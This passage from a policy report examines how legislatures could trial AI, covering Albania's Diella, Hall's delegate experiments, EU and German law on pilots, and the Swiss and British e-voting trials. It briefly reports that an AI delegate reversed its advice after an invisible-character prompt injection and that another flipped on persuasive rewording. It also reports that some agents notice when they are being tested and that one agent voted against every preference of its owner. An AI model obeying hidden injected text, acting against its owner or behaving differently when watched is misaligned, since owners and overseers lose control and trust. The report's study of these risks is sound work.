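| AI delegate casting unofficial votes | Unofficial | Slight, unless political data leaks | Only if owners check | Yes for a vote, no for a leak |
| AI awarding contracts | Binding | Severe | Losing bidders will look, but may not see how the AI decided | At great cost once work begins |

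Summarising replies is the best first trial, even though its errors are hard to see. The parliament can expose them with a parallel run like the housing committee's, in which the AI's output has no effect. Replies arrive by the thousand, so the test gives plenty of evidence.

The unofficial delegate is safer to test, but the parliament would learn little about its own work from the trial. This option suits volunteers who want to know whether a delegate can learn their views. Drafting is a reasonable second trial, starting with technical bills that a government lawyer also drafts.

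The contracts proposal fails as submitted, but the parliament can give the AI less authority instead of rejecting the proposal. The AI could score 200 old tenders, including some in which auditors later found fraud, without seeing who won. If it cannot identify the bad bids, there is no need to try it on live ones.

### Albania's AI "minister"

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI bot called Diella would join his cabinet to fight corruption in government (Lenz and Gramatikov, *When Robots Start Running the Show*, September 2025). Rama said that the power to choose the winners of public tenders would pass step by step from the ministries to Diella, and that tenders would become free of corruption.

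The legal change was much smaller. The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the "virtual minister". Albania's constitution allows only people eligible to sit in parliament to be ministers, so the title seems to have given the software no power of its own.

Diella was a chatbot that the state's information technology agency built with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and the government later raised it to ministerial rank, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). It had been helping people get documents from the state's online portal since early 2025. That work is little evidence of whether it could judge a bid for a motorway, and it remains unclear whether Diella has ever decided a tender.

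A year after the announcement, the agency that built Diella is under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). A headline in the Albanian outlet 24 Orë, *OCCRP*, alleges that the agency also worked with a criminal group. Sula's *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (2026) calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. None of these accusations shows that the chatbot itself favoured a bidder. Rama still defends the project. On 25 September 2026 he told the United Nations General Assembly that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). Making services accessible is much closer to the chatbot's original job than keeping tenders free of corruption.

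Albania appears to have skipped most of the steps between offering a helpful chatbot and giving AI authority over procurement. Rama promised a gradual transfer, but the government did not say what result would justify each step or how people would oversee the system. It announced the role without publishing a test on past tenders. The agency that built the system was also a poor choice to judge it, because whoever configures a system that scores bids can make it favour some of them, and this agency bought technology through tenders itself. Albania also lacked general rules for AI. Rama told the country's second Innovation Forum that the government was preparing a national AI programme, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Forumi i Dytë i Inovacionit, zhvillimi i Inteligjencës Artificiale dhe transformimi teknologjik*.

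### Hall's programme

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, wants much faster experiments but would start them in places that can tolerate failure. Hall founded the research lab Free Systems in late 2025, and its essay *Building Political Superintelligence* sets out the programme. By "political superintelligence" Hall means tools that help citizens, representatives and institutions understand politics and act on it, not a machine that settles politics for them.

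The programme has three layers. The information layer would make voters and governments better informed. Its main obstacles are political bias in models, their reliance on poor sources, which Hall's lab found in voting advice in Japan, and public distrust of AI. Hall proposes better tests of how models handle political questions, including an especially hard test in which they forecast world events. Hall also proposes giving models paid access to good journalism and having researchers develop tools with policymakers.

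The representation layer consists of AI delegates that could watch council meetings, claim benefits their owners never applied for, file comments on regulations and suggest how to vote. Hall warns that a delegate's values may drift, that outsiders may trick it, and that the company running the model can change it at any time. An owner who asks a delegate to file a complaint against that company cannot be sure the delegate will do so. Hall wants tools that detect drift before a delegate acts on it, and a duty to the owner something like a lawyer's duty to a client, with technology that exposes violations.

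The governance layer concerns who writes the rules. Hall argues that the documents in which AI companies set out their models' values are self-regulation, since a company can rewrite its document at any time. Hall's proposed remedies include a constitutional convention for AI and commitments by companies to accept outside reviewers with the power to halt them, provided their competitors do the same. Hall would also run small simulated legislatures of AI agents to find out how they fail. Hall admits that this layer is the most speculative, because companies have little reason to give up power.

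Hall advises starting delegates on shareholder votes, school board meetings and proposals in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online bodies whose members vote on rules and shared funds. In *decisions & power*, a newsletter from a16z crypto, which invests in DAOs, Hall and Eliza Oak argue for using them because an online community can redesign its constitution repeatedly, whereas no government wants researchers to keep changing its constitution to see what happens. Hall discloses consulting income from a16z crypto, Forum AI and Meta, which all have an interest in this field.

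Some of these places are riskier than others. Shareholder votes can have very high stakes. The bank JPMorgan, for example, is reportedly building an AI system to help vote on $7 trillion of clients' assets. Risk also depends on what the AI is allowed to do. Letting an agent vote on a school board's decision to close a school is much riskier than letting it read the board's agenda and alert parents, which is a modest trial. Institutions should therefore grade each use by its risk, whatever the venue.

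### What happened in the lab's trials

Hall's lab tested several of these problems directly. For Free Systems' *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, it ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each agent summarised a technical document as "Worker C" in a team of four. Half had their work accepted quickly, while the others had to revise adequate work five or six times without being told why. The lab also varied the agents' pay, their manager's manner and whether poor performers faced replacement. Each agent then filled in a survey of political attitudes on a scale from 1 to 7.

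Agents that had done repetitive work expressed less faith in the system they worked under. The shift was only about 2% to 5% of the scale, but for Claude Sonnet it was 0.6 standard deviations, a medium to large effect, presumably because the model's answers varied little between sessions. Pay and how politely the agents were treated made no big difference. In a smaller follow-up, agents wrote notes for their successors, and those who received notes from the repetitive job also expressed less faith in the system, although their own work was easy.

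The study measured what agents stated in a survey. Hall told Stanford's magazine that the lab still wants to connect drift to behaviour (Gilson, 2026, *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy*). An agent that complains about inequality may still summarise a school budget accurately. But a delegate that reads dull documents for years and keeps notes is in much the same position as Worker C, so a trial should ask it the same questions at the start and the end.

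The voting trial gave more practical results. In Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, Hall trained a personal delegate, which gave the advice Hall wanted on a disputed proposal at Microsoft. Hall then used a prompt injection written in invisible characters, and the delegate reversed its advice.

Next Hall instructed a model to follow the principles of ISS, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, and gave it 35 real shareholder proposals. The model agreed with ISS on over 90% of them. With so few proposals, the true rate could plausibly be from about 78% to 97%. Hall had also adjusted the instructions to get a good match. In *Beyond Bias*, Lee and Souther (2026) found 75% agreement when they gave a model the ISS guidelines. Both figures measure how closely a model imitates ISS, whose advice may itself be poor.

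Most attempts to sway this version by rewording proposals failed, but it reversed its decision on one contested proposal, about diversity reporting at Disney. Hall had added a section that called the matter a priority for investors and claimed that large asset managers supported it, without changing what the proposal required of the company. Small changes to the model's instructions also changed how often it agreed with ISS, so whoever writes those instructions holds some of the power. Fortune's *When AI decides how shareholders vote, boards need to rethink governance* (2026) likewise argues that using AI in company votes generally moves judgment into the design of the system, where fewer people can see it.

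Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes an experiment in which AI agents had to make decisions together. Hall gave them conflicting goals and too few tokens to meet every goal, and encouraged them to write a constitution. Over twelve sessions, the constitution grew from under 200 words to almost 10,000. The agents spent nearly all their debates on procedural amendments and passed little of substance. Hall reports no repeated runs with different rules, so the cause could be the models or the set-up.

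In the same article, 30 students each trained an agent to vote as they would on ten shareholder proposals. The agents matched their owners 62% of the time. Hall compares this with the 50% expected from coin flips, but an agent that always voted yes might also beat 50% if the students liked most of the proposals. Two agents matched their owners on all ten proposals, and their owners had made them ask hard questions or argue back. When the agents then bargained over three proposals in a mock legislature, many paid for votes that were already going their way, and one voted against every preference its owner had.

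The exact rates are out of date, but a parliament could reuse the methods, especially the test of rewording a text without changing its substance.

### The trouble with low stakes

Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, follows a rule similar to Hall's for new ways of voting. In a transcript on SayIt, an online archive of conversations, Tang explains that Taiwan does not allow electronic voting for presidents and mayors because fraud there would do great harm, but it does use quadratic voting to set priorities for the Presidential Hackathon, a government innovation contest. In quadratic voting, casting *n* votes for one option uses *n*² points, so people can express strong support, but each extra vote uses more points than the last. In another conversation on SayIt, Tang suggests starting with 100 people who can reach decisions with the help of digital tools, then trying 20,000,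 then a million.

Špecián's concern that stakes can be too low applies to Tang's rule and also came up in Hall's class. The tokens in that class could buy nothing outside the game, and Hall concluded that agents with made-up tokens reveal little about real bargaining.

Attackers respond to stakes. Suppose an attack on an AI that scores grant applications costs €5,000 to prepare and works one time in ten. On average, it is profitable only if the grant is worth more than €50,000. A pilot with €10,000 grants will probably attract no attacks, however weak the system is, so a clean record there is not evidence that the system would be safe with €1 million grants. Models may also behave differently in a test. Free Systems' *Things Are Getting Stranger* reports that the lab's agents sometimes notice they are being tested, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of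 evaluation transcripts.

Trials with small but real stakes can partly show how much authority to give AI. Edge Esmeralda (2026), a temporary village in California, offered every attendee a personal AI agent for a month. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* reports that 239 agents allocated a community treasury on their owners' behalf, funding things like printer filament, a trauma-imaging study and a strange bucket hat. Participants sent their agents 4,866 recorded messages, or about 20 per agent, so the agents spent real money with fairly little instruction. The attendees were people from technology, science and policy who had chosen to come, and they may be more forgiving of an agent's mistakes than the residents of an ordinary town.

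A parliament can also pay outsiders to attack its pilot, with a prize large enough to make the effort worthwhile. This would reproduce some of the motives of real attackers, but not the pressure on a member whose seat depends on the result.

### Should some powers stay off limits?

If low-stakes trials can't show how an AI would handle serious power, an institution has to either test it at high stakes or leave the power with people. The European Parliament's resolution and the POPVOX Foundation both reserve political decisions for humans. One reason, according to Lenz and Gramatikov, is that the process of democracy matters as much as its outcome. People learn to live together by reading about candidates, arguing with neighbours and changing their minds. If that is right, even an AI delegate that predicted its owner's choices perfectly would deprive people of some of that learning, and a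 test of its accuracy wouldn't measure the loss.

A trial can also bind people who refused to take part in it. If a parliament let AI delegates decide ten bills as a pilot, the ten laws would apply to everybody. Unlike participants in a medical trial, who can usually withdraw, the people affected would have no way to opt out.

Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, argues for giving every citizen an AI delegate that would vote on each law, with as much freedom as its owner chose to give it. Lavi accepts that developers must first solve the technical faults, and that constitutional principles would need separate procedures to protect them from swings of opinion. Lavi's most serious worry is that leaders would have to build the system and then give up power to it. Lavi answers with a version of Pascal's wager, arguing that the system will certainly never be used if nobody develops it, so developing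 it creates at least a small chance.

The wager includes only the good outcome. A small group could also develop the system, keep control of it and so hold every citizen's vote. Lavi's answer on privacy, that people now care less about keeping their politics private, is also weak, because the secret ballot also protects them from employers, relatives and vote buyers who would demand to see the delegate's record.

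The best argument against a permanent ban is that people's judgment of machines changes with experience. In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, Schneider recalls long considering AI agents too untrustworthy for governance, then starting to reconsider after reading the document Anthropic wrote to guide Claude. How much authority people will accept an AI having also depends on the decision. In *Reimagining Democracy*, Schneier (2025) is happy to let an AI time the traffic lights, but asks when anyone could feel the same about interest rates, taxation or a device that votes for its owner thousands of times a day.

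Much of the disagreement disappears if we decide which design to test separately from how much authority to give it. Researchers can test any design unofficially, including Lavi's, unless the law forbids it. A club or a DAO can go further and let delegates cast binding votes, if its members agree and can leave. But only the legislature, or voters where it would change the constitution, should be able to give an AI a state's power over people who never agreed. A pilot's organisers should not be able to grant that power because their earlier results were good.

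Under this rule, pilots will provide no direct evidence about binding AI votes in a state. That limitation seems acceptable for now. Hall, a political scientist rather than a hacker, needed about ten minutes to make a delegate act against its owner, and newer models have not yet faced attackers who could gain control of a national budget.

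## Legal powers for a trial: permissions, caps and expiry dates

A parliamentary committee probably needs no new law to run a language model on old consultation comments and then discard the output. It may need one if the trial affects current business, because public bodies can generally do only what the law allows. Planners have to check whether the body has the power to do the task, and whether the trial would break an existing rule, such as a duty to have a named official sign each decision. They also have to check whether they may use people's personal data for this purpose, and who will be responsible for mistakes.

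The legal powers a trial needs depend on how much authority the system has. EU data protection law gives people a right not to face a purely automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects, unless they explicitly consent, the decision is necessary for a contract, or a law permits it with safeguards. A ministry can therefore often test an advisory system under its existing powers, but will usually need legislation to test a binding one. Parliaments have more freedom over their own paperwork, which they regulate through standing orders and internal AI guidelines, but they can't use those rules to change how an election works.

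Legislatures have five main instruments for controlling a trial:

| Instrument | What it controls | What tends to happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Experimentation clause | Which rules the trial may set aside, and who can allow it | Officials break the law or avoid the trial |
| Regulatory sandbox | Who supervises the test, and under what plan | Developers judge their own systems |
| Cap on reach | How many people or decisions the trial may affect | The pilot grows into full deployment |
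| Duty to evaluate | Who reports on the results, on which questions and by when | Nobody has to learn anything |
| Sunset clause | When the power ends | The temporary arrangement stays |

A law can be strict on one of these and lax on another, so it helps to check each separately.

### Permission to depart from ordinary rules

In January 2002, France's Constitutional Council struck down a law that would have let Corsica's assembly try out departures from national legislation. France amended its constitution the next year. Article 37-1 now lets laws and regulations contain experimental provisions "for a limited purpose and duration". Article 72 lets local authorities depart from national rules about their powers if a law or regulation provides for the experiment, but not where the essential conditions for exercising a public freedom or constitutional right are at stake. Implementing legislation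 limited these local experiments to five years, with one extension of up to three.

German law has had experimentation clauses since the 1960s, each written for a particular statute (Menhard, *Im Namen der Innovation, ohne demokratische Kontrolle*, 2026). These clauses suspend legal requirements for a limited time so that authorities can test new procedures under realistic conditions, according to *Abschlussbericht KI-Reallabor* (2026), the state of Hesse's final report on an AI sandbox project. To test something its statute ruled out, an authority needed a clause in that statute. Menhard gives the example of using AI to check whether applications are complete.

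The Federal Testing Act (*Bundeserprobungsgesetz*), Germany's law on real-world laboratories, would replace this search for the right clause with a general clause. The Bundestag passed it on 25 June 2026. It also needs the consent of the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments and had until 25 September to respond.

The Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Stärkung des Innovations- und Wirtschaftsstandorts Deutschland durch Erprobungsfreiräume* (2026) contains the Bundestag's version. A public body that carries out federal law could apply for an exemption from rules on procedure, form, responsibilities, staffing and equipment. It could not depart from substantive law, so an office could change how it processes a housing claim but not who qualifies. The trial would still have to achieve the protective purpose of the rule it set aside. Permission would last at most four years, with one renewal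 of up to four more. The body would have to publish the scope of the trial before starting. Within six months of the trial's end, the responsible ministry would have to consider whether to change the federal rules.

Menhard objects that the law interferes with the separation of powers, requires no scientific evaluation and lets authorities run trials without documenting them publicly. The last two objections are largely right about the general clause. The ministry has to review the law afterwards, but nobody has to commission an independent study or publish the results. The same bill contains a much stronger clause for trials of the EU's digital identity wallet. It makes participation voluntary, requires the provider to tell users about the risks, sets a two-year limit and calls for a scientific evaluation. The drafters could have given the general clause similar protections.

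The objection about the separation of powers is less clear-cut. Substantive law stays in place, and the Bundestag can repeal the clause at any time. But the Bundestag would be approving trials in advance without knowing what they are, and the government would report to it only every three years.

The German states of Brandenburg, Baden-Württemberg, Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania and Hesse have comparable rules, according to Silicon Saxony (2026), a technology industry network. In May 2026 the cabinet of North Rhine-Westphalia also approved a bill that would let municipalities depart from state law.

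None of these clauses can override a constitution. In 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled against the voting computers used in the 2005 federal election because citizens could not check the essential steps of the vote without special technical knowledge. An AI system that interpreted ballots would have to meet the same standard, and no ministry could exempt it.

### Sandboxes and real-world tests in the European Union

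The EU's AI Act of 2024 provides for two kinds of supervised testing. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the details and several deadlines.

The first kind is the regulatory sandbox, which the amended text, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter VI Measures in Support of Innovation*, defines as a controlled framework in which providers can develop, train and test an innovative AI system for a limited time under regulatory supervision. The provider and the authority first agree on a plan covering the objectives, conditions, timetable and methods. At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the activities and the lessons from them. Public authorities that develop AI systems count as providers, so a ministry could use a sandbox for its own system. The European Data Protection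 Supervisor may also set one up for EU institutions.

The AI Act still applies in a sandbox, and participants remain liable for damage they cause. Their main legal benefit is that authorities will not fine them for breaches if they follow the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith.

The second kind is testing in real-world conditions outside a sandbox, which Article 60 allows for high-risk systems before their release. The provider submits a plan to the market surveillance authority, the regulator that polices AI products. If the authority does not respond within 30 days, the provider may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval. The test can last six months and can be extended for six more. Participants must normally give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's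 predictions, recommendations and decisions.

A parliament may not need either route. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the Act still excludes research and testing done before a system is released, though it treats real-world testing separately. The exclusion should cover running a model over old comments.

The Omnibus postponed several of the dates that matter to public bodies:

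| Requirement | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Each member state has a working AI sandbox | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk rules apply to listed uses, including justice and elections | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules apply to AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems meant for public authorities comply | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

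Spain started its national AI sandbox early and admitted 12 high-risk systems to it in 2025. Other countries now have until next August to open one. The European Commission has drafted common rules for setting up and supervising these sandboxes. The label alone is a poor guide to what a project does. According to Hesse's report, several German organisations call themselves AI sandboxes (*KI-Reallabore*), although most exist only to promote innovation.

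The delay fits a pattern described by De Andrade, Anttila and colleagues (2022) in *Towards an Experimental Governance Framework for Emerging Technologies*. They found that governments had been slow to take up experimental lawmaking and tended to use it after the critical stage of innovation had passed. Their report comes from Demos Helsinki, a think tank, and Open Loop, a policy programme run by Meta, which has an interest in flexible rules.

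A 2024 Utah law created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can sign "regulatory mitigation" agreements with companies. An agreement may reduce fines or give the company time to fix a violation before the state penalises it. It must limit how the technology is used, including the number, type and location of users. The company has to show that it has the expertise and money to run the test responsibly, and a plan for monitoring risks. An agreement lasts 12 months, and the office can extend it once for another 12. One of the first agreements was with ElizaChat, which makes a mental health chatbot for teenagers.

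Each agreement under Utah's law has a cap and an end date, which many public pilots lack. But the state designed the law for companies that deal with consumers, who can usually go elsewhere. Residents do not have that option when their parliament tests a chatbot.

### Which democratic uses the AI Act treats as high-risk

Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight, among other duties. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, and Springlex (2024) reproduces the entries on justice and democracy. The first covers AI that helps judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case. The second covers AI intended for "influencing the outcome of an election or referendum" or people's voting behaviour, but not systems whose output voters never see directly, such as software for organising a campaign.

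There is also a filter for listed uses that pose no significant risk. As the law firm Mishcon de Reya sets out, one test is whether the system materially influences a decision. A narrow procedural task can qualify for the exemption, as can polishing work that a person has already finished. A system that profiles individuals cannot. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* applies these rules to specific examples:

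| Use | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Chatbot that persuades voters to support a candidate | High-risk |
| Tool that matches a voter's views to a party | High-risk |
| Targeting of political advertisements | High-risk |
| Drafting of court judgments | High-risk |
| Checking the tone of campaign texts that people wrote | Listed, but exempt through the filter |
| Sorting incoming court claims by type | Listed, but exempt through the filter |
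| Neutral election chatbot on when and where to vote | Outside the category |
| Mechanical reading and counting of ballots | Outside the category |
| Transcribing court hearings | Outside the category |
| Monitoring which bills and amendments politicians submit | Outside the category |

This list covers little of a legislature's ordinary work. The housing committee's summariser does not help judges and is not meant to influence votes, so it is probably not high-risk, even though a missed argument could affect the law. An AI delegate that tells its owner how to vote in a referendum looks much like the party-matching tool, so it is probably high-risk. AI that awards public contracts, the most dangerous of the four proposals graded earlier, is not in Annex III. The legal category is therefore a poor guide to how much damage an error could do.

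Some exclusions depend heavily on the details of the task. Reading a ballot is mechanical when the cross is clear but requires judgment about what the voter meant when it is smudged. A politically neutral election chatbot can still cause people to miss their chance to vote by giving them the wrong closing time.

Classification depends mainly on the purpose the provider intended. A general chatbot may therefore fall outside the category even if millions of people ask it whom to vote for. *Intentionality Unlocked*, by the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), repeats the organisation's earlier judgment that the Act does not seem to protect elections enough.

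### Britain's electoral pilots

No country has yet run a long series of legally authorised trials of AI in elections. The closest precedents are trials in Britain and Switzerland that tested new voting technology, though not AI, on real votes.

Section 10 of the Representation of the People Act 2000 let local councils in England and Wales propose trial changes to how, when or where people voted in particular local elections, or to how the votes were counted. A minister had to approve each scheme and make an order for it, so each trial had its own legal text and applied only to the elections named there.

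The law was also unusually specific about evaluation. The independent Electoral Commission had to report on each scheme within three months of the election result. It had to judge whether turnout was higher than it would otherwise have been, whether voters found the procedure easy, whether fraud had increased and what the scheme had cost or saved. Ministers could make a successful change permanent for local elections under section 11, but only if the Commission recommended it.

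Councils were keen to use the power. The first pilots were in May 2000, and in 2002 several towns let people vote over the internet or by text message. In 2003 there were 59 pilots, including well over a dozen with electronic voting. All-postal elections had the clearest effect on turnout. About half of the electorate voted in those areas, compared with roughly a third elsewhere. Electronic voting was convenient for the people who used it, but the Commission found little sign that it brought out many new voters.

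Five areas held electronic voting pilots in May 2007: Rushmoor, Sheffield, Shrewsbury and Atcham, South Bucks, and Swindon. Other councils tested electronic counting, and some had to finish the count by hand. That August the Commission reported that the electronic voting pilots had carried an unacceptable level of risk. Councils and suppliers had too little time to prepare, and nobody had tested the systems thoroughly enough. The Commission recommended holding no more electronic voting pilots until the government had published a strategy, set up a central process for testing and approving systems, allowed more time for planning and made voter registration more secure. The government has held none since.

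As evaluator, the Commission was able to stop a popular programme without waiting for an election to be stolen. It could do this partly because it did not run the pilots or sell the technology, and partly because the law gave it a deadline and a list of questions. Still, five years passed between the first internet votes and the halt, and many of the weaknesses came from poor preparation. Requiring councils to have an approved system before they began would have dealt with those weaknesses earlier.

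The Commission had less influence over ministers who wanted to go further. In 2004 it recommended two regions for all-postal voting in the European and local elections. The government passed a separate law and used four regions. After those elections the Commission advised against all-postal voting altogether.

Something similar happened with voter identification. Section 10 pilots took place in five English areas in 2018 and ten in 2019, all in local elections. The Commission, which evaluated the pilots, said they could not show how the requirement would work in a national election with higher turnout, but Parliament still introduced it for general elections through the Elections Act 2022. Parliament was entitled to do so, because section 11 constrained ministers without limiting Parliament's power to legislate.

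### Swiss internet voting

Switzerland holds several national votes a year, which makes it a good place to test internet voting repeatedly. Its Political Rights Act lets the federal government authorise trials with interested cantons (the Swiss states) if the trials are limited in place, time and subject. Geneva held its first binding online vote in the small municipality of Anières in 2003, and online votes first counted in a federal referendum in 2004. By 2019, 15 cantons had taken part in more than 300 trials in total.

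The federal government controlled the size of the trials with caps. From 2014 these depended on what voters and auditors could verify:

| What people can check | Share of a canton's electorate | Share of the national electorate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither of the checks below | 30% | 10% |
| Each voter can check that their own vote arrived unaltered | 50% | 30% |
| Auditors can also verify the whole count | 100% | 100% |

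This combined a cap with a condition for expansion. A canton could expand only if its system gave stronger proof that the result was correct, however smoothly earlier votes had gone.

In December 2018 the government proposed ending the trial phase and making internet voting a regular option. Two months later Swiss Post, which supplied one of the systems, opened a new version to a public intrusion test. About 3,200 people registered to attack it during a four-week mock vote, with rewards of up to 50,000 francs for undetected manipulation. Nobody broke into the electronic ballot box.

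Researchers Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague found a serious flaw by reading the source code, which Swiss Post had published as federal rules required. The system used several servers to shuffle encrypted votes, so that nobody could connect a vote to a voter. Each server had to prove mathematically that it had changed the order without altering any votes. The proof was reliable only if nobody knew how some of the numbers used in it were related. The software let a server choose those numbers in a way that could reveal the relationship to its operator, who could then replace votes and still produce a proof that passed every check.

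The researchers soon found further flaws. One affected the check that let voters confirm their own votes. Four cantons were already using an older system with the same check, and Swiss Post withdrew that system before the vote of May 2019. In June the government dropped its plan to make internet voting permanent and asked for a redesign of the trials. Geneva, which had developed its own system, stopped using it the same month, mainly because of the cost.

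An institution that relied only on the intrusion test would have drawn the wrong conclusion, because the attackers had four weeks and had to follow the contest's rules. The duty to publish the code was more useful. Publication also showed that 15 years of apparently successful votes were weak evidence of whether a skilled insider could change the result, since a fraud that passed every check would have left the same clean record.

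New rules took effect in July 2022. Suppliers must let auditors verify the whole count, the Federal Chancellery commissions independent examinations of the system, and outsiders can at any time earn rewards for finding faults. The caps went back to 30% of a canton's electorate and 10% of the country's. Swiss citizens abroad and voters whose disability prevents them from voting unaided do not count towards either cap. Basel-Stadt, St Gallen and Thurgau restarted in June 2023 with a redesigned Swiss Post system, and Graubünden joined in 2024.

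In March 2026, Basel-Stadt could not count 2,048 online votes in federal referendums because the USB sticks needed to decrypt them did not work. Most of the people affected lived abroad, and by the time officials warned them to vote on paper, many could no longer do so. The missing votes were too few to change the results, and the other three cantons counted their online votes normally. Basel-Stadt suspended its trial until the end of the year and ordered an outside investigation.

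The trial's small scale kept an accident from becoming a constitutional crisis. Caps protect less well against fraud. In 2014 a Swiss initiative to limit immigration passed by about 19,000 votes, so changing some 9,700 votes from yes to no would have reversed the result. The national cap on online voting is now about 550,000 eligible voters. If half of them vote online, an attacker could reverse a result that close by changing about 3.5% of their votes.

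### Unequal treatment and consent

A pilot gives some citizens a different service from others. A resident of Swindon could vote online in 2007 when most people in England could not. If an AI system handles complaints in one district, only residents there bear the risk of its mistakes.

In 2004 the French Constitutional Council held that Parliament may authorise experiments that depart from equality before the law for a limited purpose and time, with a view to possibly extending them to everyone. It also required Parliament to define the purpose and conditions precisely enough and to respect other constitutional requirements. This rule seems sensible. The inequality is acceptable because it should produce knowledge that helps everybody, so a pilot with no evaluation loses much of its justification. An institution can reduce the unfairness by choosing the trial areas by lot and keeping the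 old service available.

Consent is easier to get for some trials than for others. The German wallet trial would be voluntary, and the AI Act makes informed consent the normal rule for real-world tests. But a committee cannot ask every resident to consent to an AI summary of a housing consultation. It could let people ask for a human to read their comments, but it would still weigh those comments against an AI summary of everyone else's.

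Nobody can opt out of some effects, such as those of a new law, so authorisation by an elected legislature has to partly replace individual consent. This is more convincing if the legislature votes on a specific trial than if it gives ministries a general power. Individual consent is not always enough either, since the Basel voters who chose to vote online had not agreed to lose their votes.

### Loopholes and automatic renewals

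Critics of sandboxes worry that companies and ministries will call something a test to avoid the rules. Supervision, a plan agreed in advance and continued liability are reasonable answers, and the AI Act requires all three in a sandbox. The Act's timetable may leave a larger gap. The high-risk rules do not apply to systems already in use on 2 December 2027 unless their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A ministry could introduce a high-risk "pilot" in November 2027, make no significant changes to its design and run it for over two and a half years without meeting the new requirements. A legislature that wants to prevent this can permit the pilot only if it meets those requirements from the start.

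Sunset clauses are a weak limit because legislatures often extend the powers that are due to expire. In 2023 France authorised an experiment with AI that scanned camera footage at large events, including the Paris Olympics, for risks such as abandoned bags and crowd surges. The law ruled out facial recognition, required an evaluation and ended the experiment on 31 March 2025. The evaluation committee found that performance varied widely, but Parliament still voted to extend the experiment to 2027 in a transport security bill. The Constitutional Council struck down the extension in April 2025 because it had too little to do with the transport bill as first introduced. The government then put another extension into its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics.

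Renewal can also be the right decision, and an expiry date at least means that somebody has to ask for it. Germany's electric mobility act lets councils offer electric cars free parking and access to bus lanes. When the act passed, ecomento's *Bundesrat billigt Elektromobilitätsgesetz* (2015) reported that it would expire in 2026. The Bundestag's *Bundesrat will Privilegierung von E-Fahrzeugen bis 2035* (2026) reports that the Bundesrat now wants to keep the privileges until 2035.

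Some laws reverse that default. Under the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission's powers to amend parts of the AI Act last five years and then renew automatically, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Under the German testing bill, a request to extend a trial under the bill's older, specialised clauses counts as approved if the authority does not answer within a month, unless the specialised law provides otherwise.

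A stronger sunset clause would limit the number of renewals and require a published evaluation before each renewal vote. The housing committee's permission to use the model could lapse after two bills unless the committee published its comparison with the staff summaries at least a month before voting to continue.

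## Designing a trial that can answer the question

The housing committee now has permission to use its language model on two bills. What it learns will depend on choices it makes before the first comment arrives: which question to ask, what comparison to make, which outcome to measure, how many people or cases to include, how long to run the trial, and who evaluates the result.

A trial needs a question that names the task, the alternative and the difference that would change the decision. "Does AI work for consultations?" is too vague to test. A better question is "On housing bills, does the model miss more arguments than two trained members of staff, and by how many?"

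The committee also has to decide which errors matter most, because a single accuracy score counts them all equally. *Four Ways to Ensure Ethical Experimentation with AI in the Public Sector* (Esposito, Gaudet and Leadholm, 2024) describes how Nava, an American government contractor, did this for a tool that helps staff find families who qualify for public benefits. Wrongly ruling out a family would be a major failure, and less serious errors would include suggesting that a family qualifies when it does not. Nava therefore planned to have caseworkers check every family the tool ruled out.

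### Four kinds of comparison

| Design | What it compares | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer simulation | Simulated people under different rules | Which rules deserve a test on people | How real people will behave |
| Laboratory experiment | Volunteers assigned by lot to different procedures | Whether a procedure causes a difference | Whether the difference survives real stakes |
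| Parallel run | AI and staff working on the same cases | How often they differ, and on what | How staff and citizens behave once the output counts |
| Randomised or stepped introduction | Offices that have the system and offices still waiting for it | The effect on real work | Rare harms, or effects that reach everybody at once |

Simulation is the cheapest design and puts no citizen at risk. Introducing AI into a working institution is the most realistic design, but mistakes affect real people. An institution can save money and trouble by using the earlier designs to discard bad ideas before trying them in a working institution.

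### Simulated citizens

*Testing Deliberative Democracy Through Digital Twins* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2025) proposes that researchers try out the rules of citizens' assemblies on a computer first. Real assemblies are expensive, hard to repeat and tied to local circumstances, and their rules are hard to change halfway through. Laboratory volunteers may drop out, or avoid disagreeing because they know researchers are watching.

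The "digital twin" in this proposal is a model of a whole group, not one person's AI delegate. For an assembly on environmental spending, the designers would give each simulated resident an age, income and education typical of the city. They would use data from the city's online participation platforms to set how likely each resident is to speak, drop out or change their mind after hearing a respected neighbour. They could then simulate the assembly many times, choosing members by lot, by quota or from volunteers, and see which method leads the most minority residents to drop out.

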